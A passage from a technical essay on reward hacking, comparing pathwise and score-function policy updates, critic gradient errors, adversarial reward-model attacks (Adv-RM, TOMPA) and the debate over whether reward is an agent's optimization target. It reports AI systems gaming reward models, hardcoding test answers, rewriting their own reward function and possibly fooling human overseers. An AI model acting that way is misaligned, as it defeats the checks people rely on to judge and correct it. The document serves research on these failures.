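| Original FLUX.1-dev | None | 0.289 | 0.678 | 9.8% | 5.3% |
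| ReFL | Pathwise | 0.298 | 0.656 | 6.6% | 3.1% |
| DRaFT-LV | Pathwise | 0.296 | 0.636 | 9.7% | 4.7% |
| DanceGRPO | Score-function | 0.297 | 0.585 | 8.5% | 3.7% |

Pathwise methods were faster, since DanceGRPO needed 20 to 30 times as much computation. Shen and colleagues also report that pathwise methods visibly changed the images within 30 steps, while GRPO needed more than 100.

The severity results show no such pattern. DanceGRPO's overall rating falls between those of the two pathwise methods, and its GenEval score fell the most. The differences in overall rating are small. If each of the 500 prompts counts as one judgement, a percentage near 4 has a standard error of about 0.9 points.

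The experiment is also limited because ReFL and DRaFT-LV train only the late denoising steps, which could by itself make them more prone to hacking. Each method appears at only one learned score, and HPSv2.1 rose by less than 0.01. DRaFT had raised HPSv2 by more than 0.07 on Stable Diffusion, so a difference could still appear with heavier optimization.

Related experiments give mixed results. In Agrawal and colleagues' maze test, a gradient-based planner exploited the world model, while a sampling planner barely did. In an experiment on designing robot bodies, REINFORCE produced slightly worse designs than gradient ascent, and both methods' designs were much worse than the best recorded one. Neither experiment compared the methods at equal learned scores.

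Liang and colleagues took already trained image generators and either followed the critic's gradient while generating one image or generated several images and kept the one the critic scored highest. Following the gradient gave a higher reward on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but a lower one on Stable Diffusion 3.5. They measured only the reward, so the results don't show which method exploited it more.

### Visible shortcuts and hidden patterns

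The visible faults are similar for both kinds of update. DanceGRPO's images sometimes had excessive gloss and bright edges, much like the smooth, saturated images that reward backpropagation produces. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) also lists artefacts, oversaturated colours and a loss of variety in style late in training. It describes a classification that divides reward hacking in images into over-stylization, where one style dominates, and deformation, where objects are misshapen.

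None of these comparisons tested for patterns too faint to see. Pathwise training may produce more of them, because it computes how the reward changes with each pixel and can run without noise in the later denoising steps. Score-function training would take longer to find such a pattern and would tend to find large, common features such as colour and gloss first, because ordinary samples already vary in them. This is a prediction about the kind of exploit, and it could hold even if both methods exploit the reward equally severely.

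### An experiment that could settle it

Gao and colleagues' set-up would work for images too. A large gold reward model would label pairs of images, and a smaller proxy would learn from those labels. Researchers would then train the same image generator against the frozen proxy, with score-function updates in some runs and pathwise updates in others. Everything else would have to match, including the prompts, the trainable weights and the random noise added at each denoising step.

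They would save checkpoints throughout training and plot the gold score against the proxy score. If the curves coincide, the two kinds of update differ only in speed. If the pathwise curve is lower, they would next increase the number of samples per score-function update. With enough samples, the two updates become identical, so the gap should close, which would mean that the noise in ordinary score-function training had kept the gold score higher.

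Another set of pathwise runs, with random noise only at the start of denoising, would show how much the results depend on the policy's randomness. The researchers should also report KL divergence, but not rely on it alone, for the reason explained in the 10,000-pixel example.

To look for hidden patterns, they could remove detail too faint to see from the images, as suggested earlier, and also score the images with a second proxy that has a different architecture. If one estimator's gains disappear more often under these tests, it relies more on hidden patterns. Finally, people should rate some of the images, because the gold model may share the proxy's errors.

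The main obstacle is compute, because the score-function runs must continue until they reach the same proxy scores as the pathwise runs. A smaller generator would make repeated runs feasible.

### Does fresh feedback solve the problem?

The experiments above mostly keep the evaluator fixed. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that exploitation would remain a serious risk even if the evaluator were regularly corrected. It calls a reward model or other overseer a "helper" and the system in training the "main system". When training maximizes the helper's score, exploiting the helper is part of the main system's training objective. Gradient descent can find exploits even if the main system does not plan or intend to exploit the helper.

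FAR.AI rates the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, and as low to medium for imitation learning, where the goal is only to match recorded examples. Its evidence that helpers are vulnerable includes an attack on KataGo, a superhuman Go program. An opponent trained with less than 14% of KataGo's computation beat it 97% of the time.

The argument also distinguishes attackers who can only query a helper from those who have its weights. Score-function updates need only queries, whereas pathwise updates need the weights to compute the helper's gradient. On this view, pathwise training makes the helper easier to attack, although both methods give the policy the same incentive to attack it.

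Critics reply that a reward model only has to be right about the outputs the current policy produces. If the policy learns to produce bad outputs that the reward model overrates, those outputs appear in the next batch that people judge, and retraining corrects the reward model. Each round of feedback then makes a little more optimization safe. A less robust reward model can still work with more rounds of feedback, and larger models have tended to need less feedback.

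FAR.AI accepts that such corrections help but warns that the main system may find errors faster than people can correct them, or may learn to fool the people too. If each correction fixes only one of many exploits, people could also have to make an impractical number of judgements. One possible safeguard is to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each correction and retrain it with the new reward model, so that the final policy doesn't keep behaviour that the old errors rewarded.

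Existing results partly support each position. In the language-model experiment by Ye and colleagues, a student exploited a frozen discriminator but not one that kept training. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, repeated retraining on human feedback slows over-optimization, but each round brings a smaller improvement.

The speed of pathwise updates matters more when people have to correct the learned reward during training. If new human judgements arrive once a day, a pathwise run can move the policy much further between corrections than a score-function run on the same hardware. Engineers could pause training for new feedback whenever the policy's score under the learned reward has risen by a set amount, however little time has passed.

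## What makes the gradients of a critic or reward model trustworthy?

The gradient of a learned evaluator is trustworthy if following it raises the real score. Accurate predictions don't guarantee this. In the earlier ripple example, a value error of 0.01 came with a slope error of 1. Engineers can fit the slope directly, smooth the evaluator, make it pessimistic, keep the policy near its data, or retrain the evaluator on outputs it scores wrongly. These remedies address different errors, and all of them can miss an error that neither the data nor a second model reveals.

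### From value errors to slope errors

Suppose a critic's value error never exceeds ε, and the slope of that error changes by at most K per unit of action. A slope error of size g then needs a distance of at least g/K to fade to zero. Over that distance on both sides, the value error changes by at least g²/K in total. It can't change by more than 2ε, so

g ≤ √(2εK)

For the ripple 0.01 sin(100x), the maximum size of the error's second derivative, K, is 100, and the limit on the slope error is 1.4. For the broader error 0.01 sin(20x), K is 4 and the limit is 0.28. Accurate values therefore imply accurate slopes only when the error is also smooth. Even then, with K fixed, cutting the value error to a quarter only halves the limit.

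The policy gradient depends on the slopes. D'Oro and Jaśkowski (2020), in *How to Learn a Useful Critic?*, prove that for a deterministic policy π

‖∇J − ∇Ĵ‖ ≤ L/(1 − γ) · E‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ̂(s, a)‖, at a = π(s)

Here ∇Ĵ is the policy gradient computed with the learned critic Q̂, and L limits how strongly the action responds to the policy's weights. The critic's value error doesn't appear in the bound.

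They also measured how well critics learn gradients. On a pendulum task, they kept a randomly initialized actor fixed, trained only its critic, and compared the critic's gradients with exact ones from a differentiable simulator. A conventionally trained critic completely failed to predict the exact gradients.

Yet such critics often produce good policies, which D'Oro and Jaśkowski call surprising. One likely reason is that an actor only needs a roughly uphill direction, and new trials correct many of its mistakes. But *Compatible Gradient Approximations for Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2024) points out that the critic's gradient is not guaranteed to point even roughly uphill. It instead estimates the slope from the critic's values at slightly altered actions, without differentiating the critic.

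### Fitting the slope itself

MAGE, the method that D'Oro and Jaśkowski propose, trains the critic's slope as well as its value. It calculates a target for the slope by differentiating the usual critic target through a learned model of the environment:

target slope = ∂r/∂a + γ · ∂s′/∂a · ∂Q̂(s′, π(s′))/∂s′

The last factor includes the effect of the next state on the next action. Suppose one more newton-metre of torque raises the robot arm's immediate reward by 0.02 and moves the joint by 0.1 radians, and each radian adds 0.05 to the value of the next state. With a discount of 0.99, the target slope is 0.02 + 0.99 × 0.1 × 0.05, or about 0.025 per newton-metre.

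The critic's loss is the size of the slope error plus λ times the size of the value error, with λ = 0.2 in the main experiments. The value term was essential. Without it, for reasons D'Oro and Jaśkowski don't know, the critic's slope on the pendulum task soon fell to near zero everywhere, even when the exact dynamics replaced the learned model.

On simulated control tasks, with five runs each, MAGE learned at least as fast as three baselines during the first 100,000 steps. One baseline differed from MAGE only in the critic's loss, so that comparison is good evidence that fitting the slope helped. The actor followed the critic's gradient, so these were pathwise experiments.

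The evidence for a long-term advantage is weaker. D'Oro and Jaśkowski report that MAGE reached a return of about 9,640 on a running task in 3 million steps, while TD3 took 10 million. But Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger report the same TD3 return for runs of 1 million steps in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018).

MAGE roughly doubles training time, and its slope targets contain errors from the learned model's derivatives. Replacing its group of eight models with a single small one reduced returns on a pushing task.

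*Distributional value gradients for stochastic environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) reports that MAGE also struggles when transitions or rewards are noisy. The paper's method learns a distribution over returns and their gradients instead of a single estimate of each. Repeated updates provably converge if γκ < 1, where γ is the discount factor and κ grows with how sharply the environment and the policy react to small changes. If κ is 1.5, the guarantee requires a discount factor below 0.67, at which a reward ten steps away counts for less than 2% of its value. A better critic doesn't remove this limit when the environment's own dynamics are this sensitive.

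### Smoothing the critic

In some tasks the exact slope is useless. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (Na and Lee, 2026) gives an example with one state and actions between −1 and 1. The reward is 1 in a narrow interval around 0.5 and 0 elsewhere, so the true slope is zero almost everywhere. A DDPG critic trained on this task had irregular bumps, which gave the actor noisy gradients.

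A more useful slope comes from averaging the value over nearby actions, since the average starts to rise before the action reaches the interval. Na and Lee add Gaussian noise w, scaled by σ, to the next action in the critic's target. They also replace the critic's slope in the actor's update with the average of

Q̂(s, π(s) + σw) · w/σ

This is a score-function estimate that uses the critic's values. For a continuous critic, it has the same average as the critic's slope at the noisy actions, so the smoothing probably matters more than avoiding the derivative. The method was competitive with DDPG on ordinary rewards and clearly better on most tasks whose rewards were divided into discrete levels.

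TD3 smooths only the target, by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, limited to ±0.5, to the next action before the target critic evaluates it. Fujimoto and colleagues justify the noise by arguing that similar actions should have similar values. Removing it lowered the return on a one-legged hopper from 3,305 to 2,393 but made almost no difference on a four-legged ant. In a one-step task, the noise would have no effect because the target contains no next action.

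### What a Lipschitz limit guarantees

A function's Lipschitz constant L is its steepest slope, so a step of length η can raise an evaluator's score by at most Lη. In the earlier 10,000-pixel example, every slope was 0.01 or −0.01, so L was 1. Changing each pixel by 0.01 is a step of length 1, and it raised the score by 1.0, the most this bound allows. True quality depended on only 100 of those pixels, so its Lipschitz constant was 0.1. An evaluator whose Lipschitz constant was limited to 0.1 could therefore represent true quality perfectly, and the same step would raise its score by at most 0.1.

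Two common methods limit how sharply the evaluator's output can change with its input. A gradient penalty adds a penalty to the training loss when the evaluator's slope with respect to its input is too large. It acts only on the inputs where training measures the slope, and the policy may move to others. Spectral normalization limits the slope at all inputs by dividing each layer's weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any vector. With standard piecewise-linear units, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most the product of its layers' constants. For example, three layers that can each double a distance give a limit of 8, which normalization reduces to 1.

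*Robust Control with Gradient Uncertainty* (2025) warns that an aggressive actor may exploit large critic gradients that are only errors, which is a reason to limit how steep the critic can be. But real returns can be steep too, for instance when a slightly different torque makes a robot fall, and a strict limit would keep the critic from representing that drop.

In the earlier experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, a smoother world model made gradient-based planning competitive with sampling. This is some of the best evidence that smoothing helps pathwise optimization.

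### How a smooth gradient can hide an error

A Lipschitz limit restricts how fast the score can rise, but the score may still rise in the wrong direction. The straight-line critic from the first robot-arm example has a constant slope of 0.025, yet it overrates a torque of 5 by 0.10. An image evaluator with a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 could respond only to pixels that have nothing to do with quality.

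Smoothing can also hide signs that the evaluator's gradients are wrong. Suppose the true score is −(x − 2)², and the evaluator adds a ripple of 0.01 sin(100x) and a linear error of 0.5(x − 2). Without smoothing, the ripple makes the slopes at neighbouring actions differ by up to 2, so an engineer could notice the problem. Averaging over noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 removes almost all of this variation. The remaining slope is consistent from sample to sample but too high by 0.5 everywhere, so the policy settles at 2.25 instead of 2.

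The flat critic in the MAGE experiment is an extreme case, because its slope was perfectly smooth but contained no information. Checking whether an evaluator is right requires real outcomes from the actions the policy has moved toward.

### Overestimation and TD3's second critic

Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates favours those that are too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and a critic independently rates each at +1 or −1 with equal probability. The higher rating is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5 instead of the true value of 0.

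Fujimoto and colleagues prove a version of this for actors that follow a critic's gradient. Take two small steps of equal length from the current policy, one along the critic's slope, ending at action a₁, and one along the true slope, ending at a₂. Then

Q̂(a₁) ≥ Q̂(a₂) ≥ Q(a₂) ≥ Q(a₁)

The first inequality holds because a₁ follows the steepest rise in the critic's rating, and the last because a₂ follows the steepest rise in true value. The middle inequality is the assumption that the critic doesn't underrate a₂. So the critic overrates a₁, the action the policy will take, or at best rates it correctly.

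"Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods" found clear overestimation in DDPG on a hopper and a two-legged walker by comparing its value estimates with the average return over 1,000 episodes. In a related hopper test, the critic's estimates settled even without slowly changing target networks, as long as the policy stayed fixed. They diverged when the policy trained on them, which suggests that the interaction between actor and critic caused the divergence.

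TD3 addresses this by using the lower of two critics' ratings in the critic target, a method SAC later adopted. TD3 also updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so that the critics' errors can shrink between actor updates. The table shows the average return over ten runs when Fujimoto and colleagues removed one component at a time.

| Version | Half-cheetah | Hopper | Walker | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
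| Full TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| Without the minimum | 9,793 | 1,837 | 2,579 | 850 |
| Without target noise | 8,988 | 2,393 | 4,034 | 4,155 |
| Without delayed actor updates | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |

The minimum mattered most on three of the four robots, especially the ant, but removing it slightly improved the half-cheetah's result.

*Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes how taking the minimum of the critics' estimates leads to underestimated values. Fujimoto and colleagues consider this much less harmful than overestimation, because the policy avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread the error. But the error can last, because an agent that never tries a good action collects no data that would raise its estimated value.

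### Which critic's slope does the actor follow?

Taking the minimum of the critics' values gives a more cautious estimate, but the critic with the lower value doesn't necessarily have the more accurate slope. Suppose two critics rate the robot arm's torques as follows.

| | Value at torque 2 | Slope at torque 2 | Value at torque 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real reward | −0.010 | 0.020 | −0.040 |
| Critic 1 | −0.008 | 0.030 | 0.060 |
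| Critic 2 | −0.012 | −0.010 | 0.050 |

TD3's actor always follows critic 1, so at a torque of 2 it uses a slope of 0.030 and increases the torque. SAC's actor follows whichever critic gives the lower rating. Here critic 2 does, and its slope of −0.010 has the wrong sign. An actor that follows the average of the critics uses a slope of 0.010, which has the right sign but is half the true size.

At a torque of 5, both critics greatly overestimate the reward. The lower estimate is 0.050, which is 0.090 above the real reward. The two estimates differ by only 0.010, so the gap between them is a poor guide to the size of the error.

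Each critic's error has a part shared by all the critics and an individual part. If the individual parts are independent, averaging N critics reduces their standard deviation by a factor of √N. If they are also Gaussian, taking the minimum of two critics lowers the estimate by about 0.56 standard deviations of the individual parts on average. Neither operation changes the shared part, so its gradient still enters the actor's update.

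The critics are likely to share errors because they usually have the same architecture, learn from the same data and, in TD3 and SAC, train toward the same target. Often they differ only in their starting weights.

### Larger ensembles

*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced REDQ, which uses ten critics. For each update, REDQ picks two critics at random and uses the lower of their value estimates in the target, while the actor follows the average gradient of all ten. The critics train 20 times for every environment step, which makes good use of scarce data but would normally increase their errors.

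Chen and colleagues measured the critics' average error and how much it varied across the states and actions the policy visited. They argue that the variation matters as much as the average, because a uniform error doesn't change how the critic ranks actions. A uniform error also doesn't change the critic's gradient with respect to the action. REDQ's error was slightly negative and nearly uniform for most of training. When SAC was trained equally often, its error varied widely and it learned much more slowly on the Ant task.

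This is encouraging for pathwise training, though it doesn't directly test the slopes. A critic's error could be the same at every action the policy takes and still rise steeply toward an action it hasn't tried. REDQ's theoretical analysis also assumes that the critics' errors are independent and average to zero, which rules out a shared error. The ensemble also takes a lot of computation, so *Dropout Q-Functions for Doubly Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2021) looks for a smaller one.

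The evidence on reward-model ensembles for language models comes from score-function training and from choosing among sampled answers. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier work, including 2023 studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues, as showing that ensembles slow reward hacking but don't prevent it.

Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between two reward models indicates a bad answer, using a larger reward model to measure quality. The correlation between disagreement and quality was only −0.05 for ordinary answers from the language model, but −0.70 for answers designed to exploit one of the two reward models. Strong disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a bad answer, but penalizing small disagreements mostly adds noise.

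An ensemble doesn't necessarily judge ordinary answers better either. On a benchmark of helpfulness and harmlessness, *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (Lochab and Zhang, 2025) reports an average win rate of 42.7% for a single reward model and 41.1% to 41.9% for three ways of combining an ensemble. The paper's own method adds a small network that learns which scores are plausible for an answer and corrects the original score accordingly. It reached 46.0% and also delayed reward hacking in PPO training.

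### Lowering the value of unfamiliar actions

An ensemble is pessimistic where its members disagree. Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in 2020 for training on fixed data, is pessimistic where the policy departs from the data. It adds a term to the critic's loss that lowers the ratings of actions the policy favours and raises the ratings of recorded ones. In a simple form, if the critic could set the value of every action separately, the result would be

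Q̂(a) = y(a) − α(μ(a)/β(a) − 1)

where y is the usual target, μ is the probability that the policy chooses the action, β is its frequency in the data and α sets the strength. With α = 0.01, an action that the policy chooses ten times as often as the data do loses 0.09. An action that is equally common in both loses nothing.

Since the ratio μ/β is highest for actions that are rare in the data, the correction adds a slope toward actions that are common in the data. This protects against errors the critics share, because it doesn't depend on disagreement between them. But the added slope is a deliberate error. If the best torque lies outside the data, the slope pulls the policy away from it, much as conservative objective models did when α was too large.

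The version for continuous actions builds on SAC, so its actor does climb the altered critic's slope.

### Keeping the policy close to its data

Engineers can also leave the critic alone and restrict the policy. A behaviour-cloning term penalizes the distance between the policy's action and a recorded action a, so that the actor maximizes

Q̂(s, π(s)) − λ(π(s) − a)²

The policy stops where the critic's slope equals 2λ times the distance the policy has moved. If the critic's Lipschitz constant is L, that distance is at most L/(2λ).

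Suppose the recorded torque is 2 and the critic is the straight line with slope 0.025. With λ = 0.1, the policy moves only to 2.125, and its real reward improves from −0.010 to −0.008. With λ = 0.01, it moves to 3.25, close to the optimum at 3. With λ = 0.005, it reaches 4.5, where the real reward is −0.023, worse than at the start. The critic's error is the same in all three cases. The best λ depends on how far the critic's slope can be trusted, and we may not be able to tell that from the fixed data.

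REPPO, the 2025 pathwise method that trains on fresh data, limits the policy's KL divergence from the latest data-collecting policy. When Voelcker and colleagues removed REPPO's main components one at a time, only removing the KL limit made it perform worse than PPO. Removing layer normalization had a much smaller effect.

This result differs from the earlier finding that a KL penalty mostly delays over-optimization of a reward model because REPPO's reference policy moves. After each small policy change, the robot tries the new actions and the critic learns from the results. The limit then applies to the next change. When a penalty ties a language model to its original version and the reward model is frozen, the reward model does not learn from the new outputs.

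The amount of fresh data also matters. When Voelcker and colleagues reduced the data in each batch, REPPO's average performance fell steadily, whereas PPO did best with small and medium batches. They suggest that more data helps the critic generalize, which a pathwise actor needs because it uses the critic's gradient at actions the robot hasn't tried.

### Training on outputs that fool the reward model

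Adversarial training looks for an evaluator's errors before the real policy can exploit them. Adv-RM, the method that Bukharin and colleagues developed for language models, works as follows:

1. It trains an attacking language model to write answers that the target reward model scores highly and a second reward model scores poorly.
2. It keeps answers that beat the target model's average score for the prompt and cause unusually strong disagreement.
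3. It adds about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer as the better one and an attack as the worse one.
4. It trains a new reward model from scratch and attacks it again.

The attacks worked on large, highly ranked reward models. Human judges confirmed that the attacker's answer was worse, despite its higher score, in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter one. Training a policy for too long against the same reward models succeeded as an attack in only 18% to 24% of cases. The exploits included answers that repeated the prompt, had gibberish in the middle or lacked punctuation.

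After two rounds of retraining, the attack no longer succeeded. Language models trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained with an ordinary one. When a larger reward model judged them, the best quality reached during training was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later and less. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so it would not have revealed most of the gain in robustness.

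The procedure took about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 attacks made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another. The procedure also misses any bad answer that both reward models rate highly, as ensembles do.

A reward model that withstands one attack may still be vulnerable to others. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) points out that Adv-RM's attacker writes natural language, so it never searches most possible inputs. The paper's own attack, TOMPA, also uses reinforcement learning but can produce unreadable text. TOMPA needs only the target reward model's score and no second reward model.

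Bukharin and colleagues trained both the attacker and the final policies with RLOO, a score-function method, so their results don't show whether Adv-RM makes a reward model's gradients trustworthy. A pathwise method such as GRADE also depends on how the reward model responds to blends of tokens, but Adv-RM's training data contain only finished text.

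## Do pathwise updates undercut the claim that reward is not the optimization target?

Pathwise updates undercut one argument for the claim, but not the claim itself. They can carry a learned evaluator's errors into a policy, including errors about actions the agent has never tried. The claim is about what a trained agent aims for when it acts, and a policy can be updated along a critic's gradient throughout training without ever aiming for a high score.

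### Turner's argument

The AI alignment researcher Alex Turner claimed in 2022 that reward is not the optimization target. Suppose a person rewards a robot for putting trash in a can. In Turner's account, the reward changes the robot's network by strengthening the computations that led to the action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. If none of those computations concerned reward, training does not strengthen reward-seeking. The robot may later learn that pressing a button produces reward and still have no reason to press it.

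Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses reward without a completed task over a completed task without reward. An agent can meet this definition even if its network contains no explicit representation of reward.

Some object that training selects for high reward and so should produce agents that seek it. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected for genetic fitness, yet people mostly pursue other things.

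A commenter on the essay pointed out that reward and task completion rarely coincide exactly. If a sensor is faulty, the robot might sometimes get reward for shaking the can, and a robot that aimed at reward would then get slightly more of it, even in training. This weakens Turner's reply, although a small advantage doesn't guarantee that training finds such a policy.

In September 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. It is unclear whether this includes DDPG and SAC. They are model-free and follow a policy gradient, but their actor updates don't reinforce an action the agent took. In the earlier DDPG example, the arm had tried a torque of 1.6, but the actor's update used the critic's slope at 2.0.

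Turner had already broadened the account in November 2022. In the revised version, reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain situations, rather than only strengthening existing computations. That describes DDPG better, because the critic supplies a direction in which to change the action, and the actor's existing weights determine how easily the action can move that way.

### What Turner later conceded

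In a later essay on reward hacking, Turner withdrew one argument, which held that an agent early in training knows nothing about reward, so training can't make reward its main goal at that stage. But language models learn about reward from their pretraining text, before reinforcement learning begins, and training could strengthen any reasoning about reward they already do.

Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, for two further reasons. Models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs chase reward, and may act it out. It also looks easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, for instance by telling it to.

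Turner still maintains that reward is not by definition an agent's goal, and that reinforcement learning won't spontaneously produce agents that mainly pursue their reward signal. On this view, the reward hacking seen in models up to 2025 was almost entirely specification gaming, finding unintended ways to pass, such as hardcoding the answers to software tests. Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials.

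A model's written reasoning can't show on its own whether reward is the model's final goal. The phrase "to get higher reward" might be shorthand for doing well, a phrase copied from pretraining text, a step toward some other goal, or a statement of the final goal. Turner therefore set a test based on behaviour, and agents trained with pathwise updates could count as counterexamples. To qualify, an agent would have to choose reward over task completion more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and try to influence the reward signal itself. It would also have to develop this behaviour from standard training, without instructions to seek reward.

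### PolicyGradientBot and ActorCriticBot

DaemonicSigil and cfoster0, two users of the forum LessWrong, argued about gradients from a critic as part of a wider debate over whether an agent's value function has to withstand a deliberate search for its errors. They imagined an agent trained to make diamonds whose value function also gives the maximum score to "Liemonds", a different object that is much easier to mass-produce.

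DaemonicSigil expected a capable agent to discover Liemonds, because making them would earn a far higher score. DaemonicSigil compared this to a person who values saving lives and concludes that freezing people's heads for later uploading would save many, despite having no past experience with uploading. cfoster0 replied that making Liemonds takes different steps from making diamonds, and that training had rewarded only the steps toward diamonds.

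To avoid talking past each other, they named specific designs.

| Design | How it works | DaemonicSigil | cfoster0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGradientBot | Rewards train a network through policy gradients | Can be misaligned, but training conveys much less about a critic's errors | Doesn't aim at reward |
| ActorCriticBot | A critic's gradients train an actor | Absorbs the critic's errors | Doesn't aim at the critic's output |
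| ThermodynamicBot | Samples a possible future, favouring high utility, and takes the action in it | Finds the utility function's errors | Agrees |

DaemonicSigil imagined an ActorCriticBot whose critic overvalues blue diamonds. The critic's gradients would be steeper for actions that obtain blue diamonds, so the actor would develop circuits that respond to blueness. In a new room with a bucket of blue paint, the actor might paint its diamonds blue. It wouldn't have to inspect the critic, because the gradients would already have trained it to favour blue.

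cfoster0 accepted that the critic shapes the actor but denied that the actor aims at high ratings. In this account, the actor doesn't choose by estimating what the critic would say about each plan. It responds to features of the situation that preceded positive feedback in the past. If the agent never reached a state in which it had counterfeit money, the critic never gave feedback on that state, and the actor never learned to value the steps that lead there. cfoster0 thought this held wherever the gradients came from.

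They agree about ThermodynamicBot, which narrows the dispute. The bot samples futures with probability proportional to exp(U/T), where U is utility and T is a temperature. SAC trains its actor toward a distribution of the same form, exp(Q/α). But ThermodynamicBot uses its utility function while choosing, whereas SAC's actor has only learned to approximate that distribution. DaemonicSigil argued that an actor trained to the lowest possible loss would always choose the action the critic scored highest, and saw no reason why the actor's shortcomings would cancel the critic's errors.

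The name "ActorCriticBot" also covers two kinds of algorithm. DaemonicSigil's argument applies to DDPG and SAC, which pass the critic's gradient to the actor, but not to PPO, which has a critic but doesn't use its gradient this way. cfoster0 was grouping PPO with other actor-critic methods. DaemonicSigil also doubted that policy gradients alone could produce impressive agents, because the gradients are so noisy. Since then, DeepSeek has trained its reasoning model R1 by applying GRPO, a policy-gradient method, to a pretrained model. An argument about critic gradients therefore doesn't apply to many of the systems that people worry about most.

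### Errors about actions the agent never tried

cfoster0's reply is right about unvisited states, at least for DDPG and SAC. Their actor updates average over recorded states, so a state that the agent never reached contributes no gradient of its own.

It fails for untried actions. In the earlier straight-line example, the critic's slope led the policy to a torque of 5, although no torque above 2.5 had been tried. The actor did receive a signal about actions it had not tried, but that signal was wrong.

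For Dreamer, the reply can fail for states too, because its actor trains on imagined states that the agent may never have visited.

Even an update at a familiar state can change behaviour in an unfamiliar one, because the actor uses the same weights in both. DaemonicSigil's paint example depends on this. The critic only has to overestimate the value of blue diamonds in the states where the actor trains, and doesn't have to evaluate buckets of paint.

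DaemonicSigil saw a "huge gulf" between the two designs because critic gradients carry so much information. A calculation shows which part of this difference comes from the gradient. Suppose the agent chooses how blue to make a diamond by drawing the blueness b from a Gaussian with standard deviation 0.1. The real reward is always 1, but the critic predicts 1 + 0.2b.

| Training signal | Average push toward blue | Standard deviation of one sample |
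|---|---|---|
| Critic's slope | 0.2 | 0 |
| Critic's score, used as a weight | 0.2 | 0.28 |
| Measured reward, used as a weight | 0 | 0 |

The last two rows subtract the mean score as a baseline. The average updates differ greatly because a learned evaluator replaces measured reward. The pathwise gradient only makes the evaluator's error reach the actor with less noise.

The two users also disagreed about what happens after a correction. DaemonicSigil imagined an actor that finds an error in its critic every 100 training steps, and people who take 50 steps to correct each one. Until the correction, training strengthens the actor's tendency to try strange tricks. The correction improves the critic but doesn't directly weaken that tendency. cfoster0 answered that useful tendencies keep gaining strength and eventually crowd it out.

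The correction affects a pathwise actor more than DaemonicSigil acknowledged. When the critic lowers its rating of an action, its slope near that action also changes, and later updates push the actor away from it. This undoes the particular trick, but neither argument settles whether a general habit of looking for tricks would survive.

### Following, representing and pursuing a score

Much of the disagreement comes from running three claims together:

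- **The update follows the evaluator.** Training changes the policy's weights along the evaluator's slope.
- **The policy represents the evaluator.** The trained network contains enough information to predict the evaluator's score, even for actions it wouldn't take.
- **The policy pursues a high score.** It chooses an action because it expects a high score, and would choose differently if it learned that the scoring had changed.

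A pathwise update follows the evaluator's gradient by construction, but this doesn't establish that the policy represents the evaluator. Suppose the robot arm has two possible critics, −(u − 3)² and 7 − 5(u − 3)², where u is the torque. They give very different scores, but a deterministic policy trained to maximise either one ends at a torque of 3. Its final output depends only on the peak's location, not its height or shape. If an error had moved the peak to 3.25, the policy would output 3.25. An evaluator's error can therefore affect the policy's behaviour even though the policy network contains no copy of the evaluator.

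A larger actor has to recognize the features that determine the critic's slope in different states. DaemonicSigil is probably right that an actor trained on a critic that gives blue things high scores would detect blueness. But detecting blueness is much simpler than predicting the critic's score for any situation, and either ability could produce the behaviour.

A policy that represents the evaluator doesn't necessarily pursue a high score either. A person can know exactly what an examiner rewards and still write the essay they think is correct. Many PPO implementations share layers between policy and critic, so one network computes both an expected return and an action, but the part that chooses the action may make little use of the expected return.

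The fact that training updates follow the critic's gradient also doesn't show that the trained policy pursues high scores from the critic. If engineers replace the arm's critic after training with one that prefers a torque of 1, the arm will still apply a torque of 3.

A system can also pursue a score without pathwise training. The cross-entropy planner in the earlier Wall experiment did so, although no gradient passed through its world model. Similarly, cfoster0 accepted that an agent is optimizing its value function when it searches a tree of possible moves and picks the one that function rates highest.

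Turner is more guarded about search. In an early footnote to the 2022 essay, he says that AIXI, an idealized agent defined as a reward maximizer, would optimize reward, but he doubts that tree search using a neural network's ratings would. He suggests that the answer depends on how much of the agent's computation is search done at the time of acting. These positions are compatible, because a planner can optimize its value function's output without trying to influence the reward signal that trained the function.

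The value-gradient hypothesis holds that GRPO's backward pass approximates a pathwise update. If it were correct, it would only extend the claim about following to language models, and wouldn't change any of this.

### Agents that aim at a grader's approval

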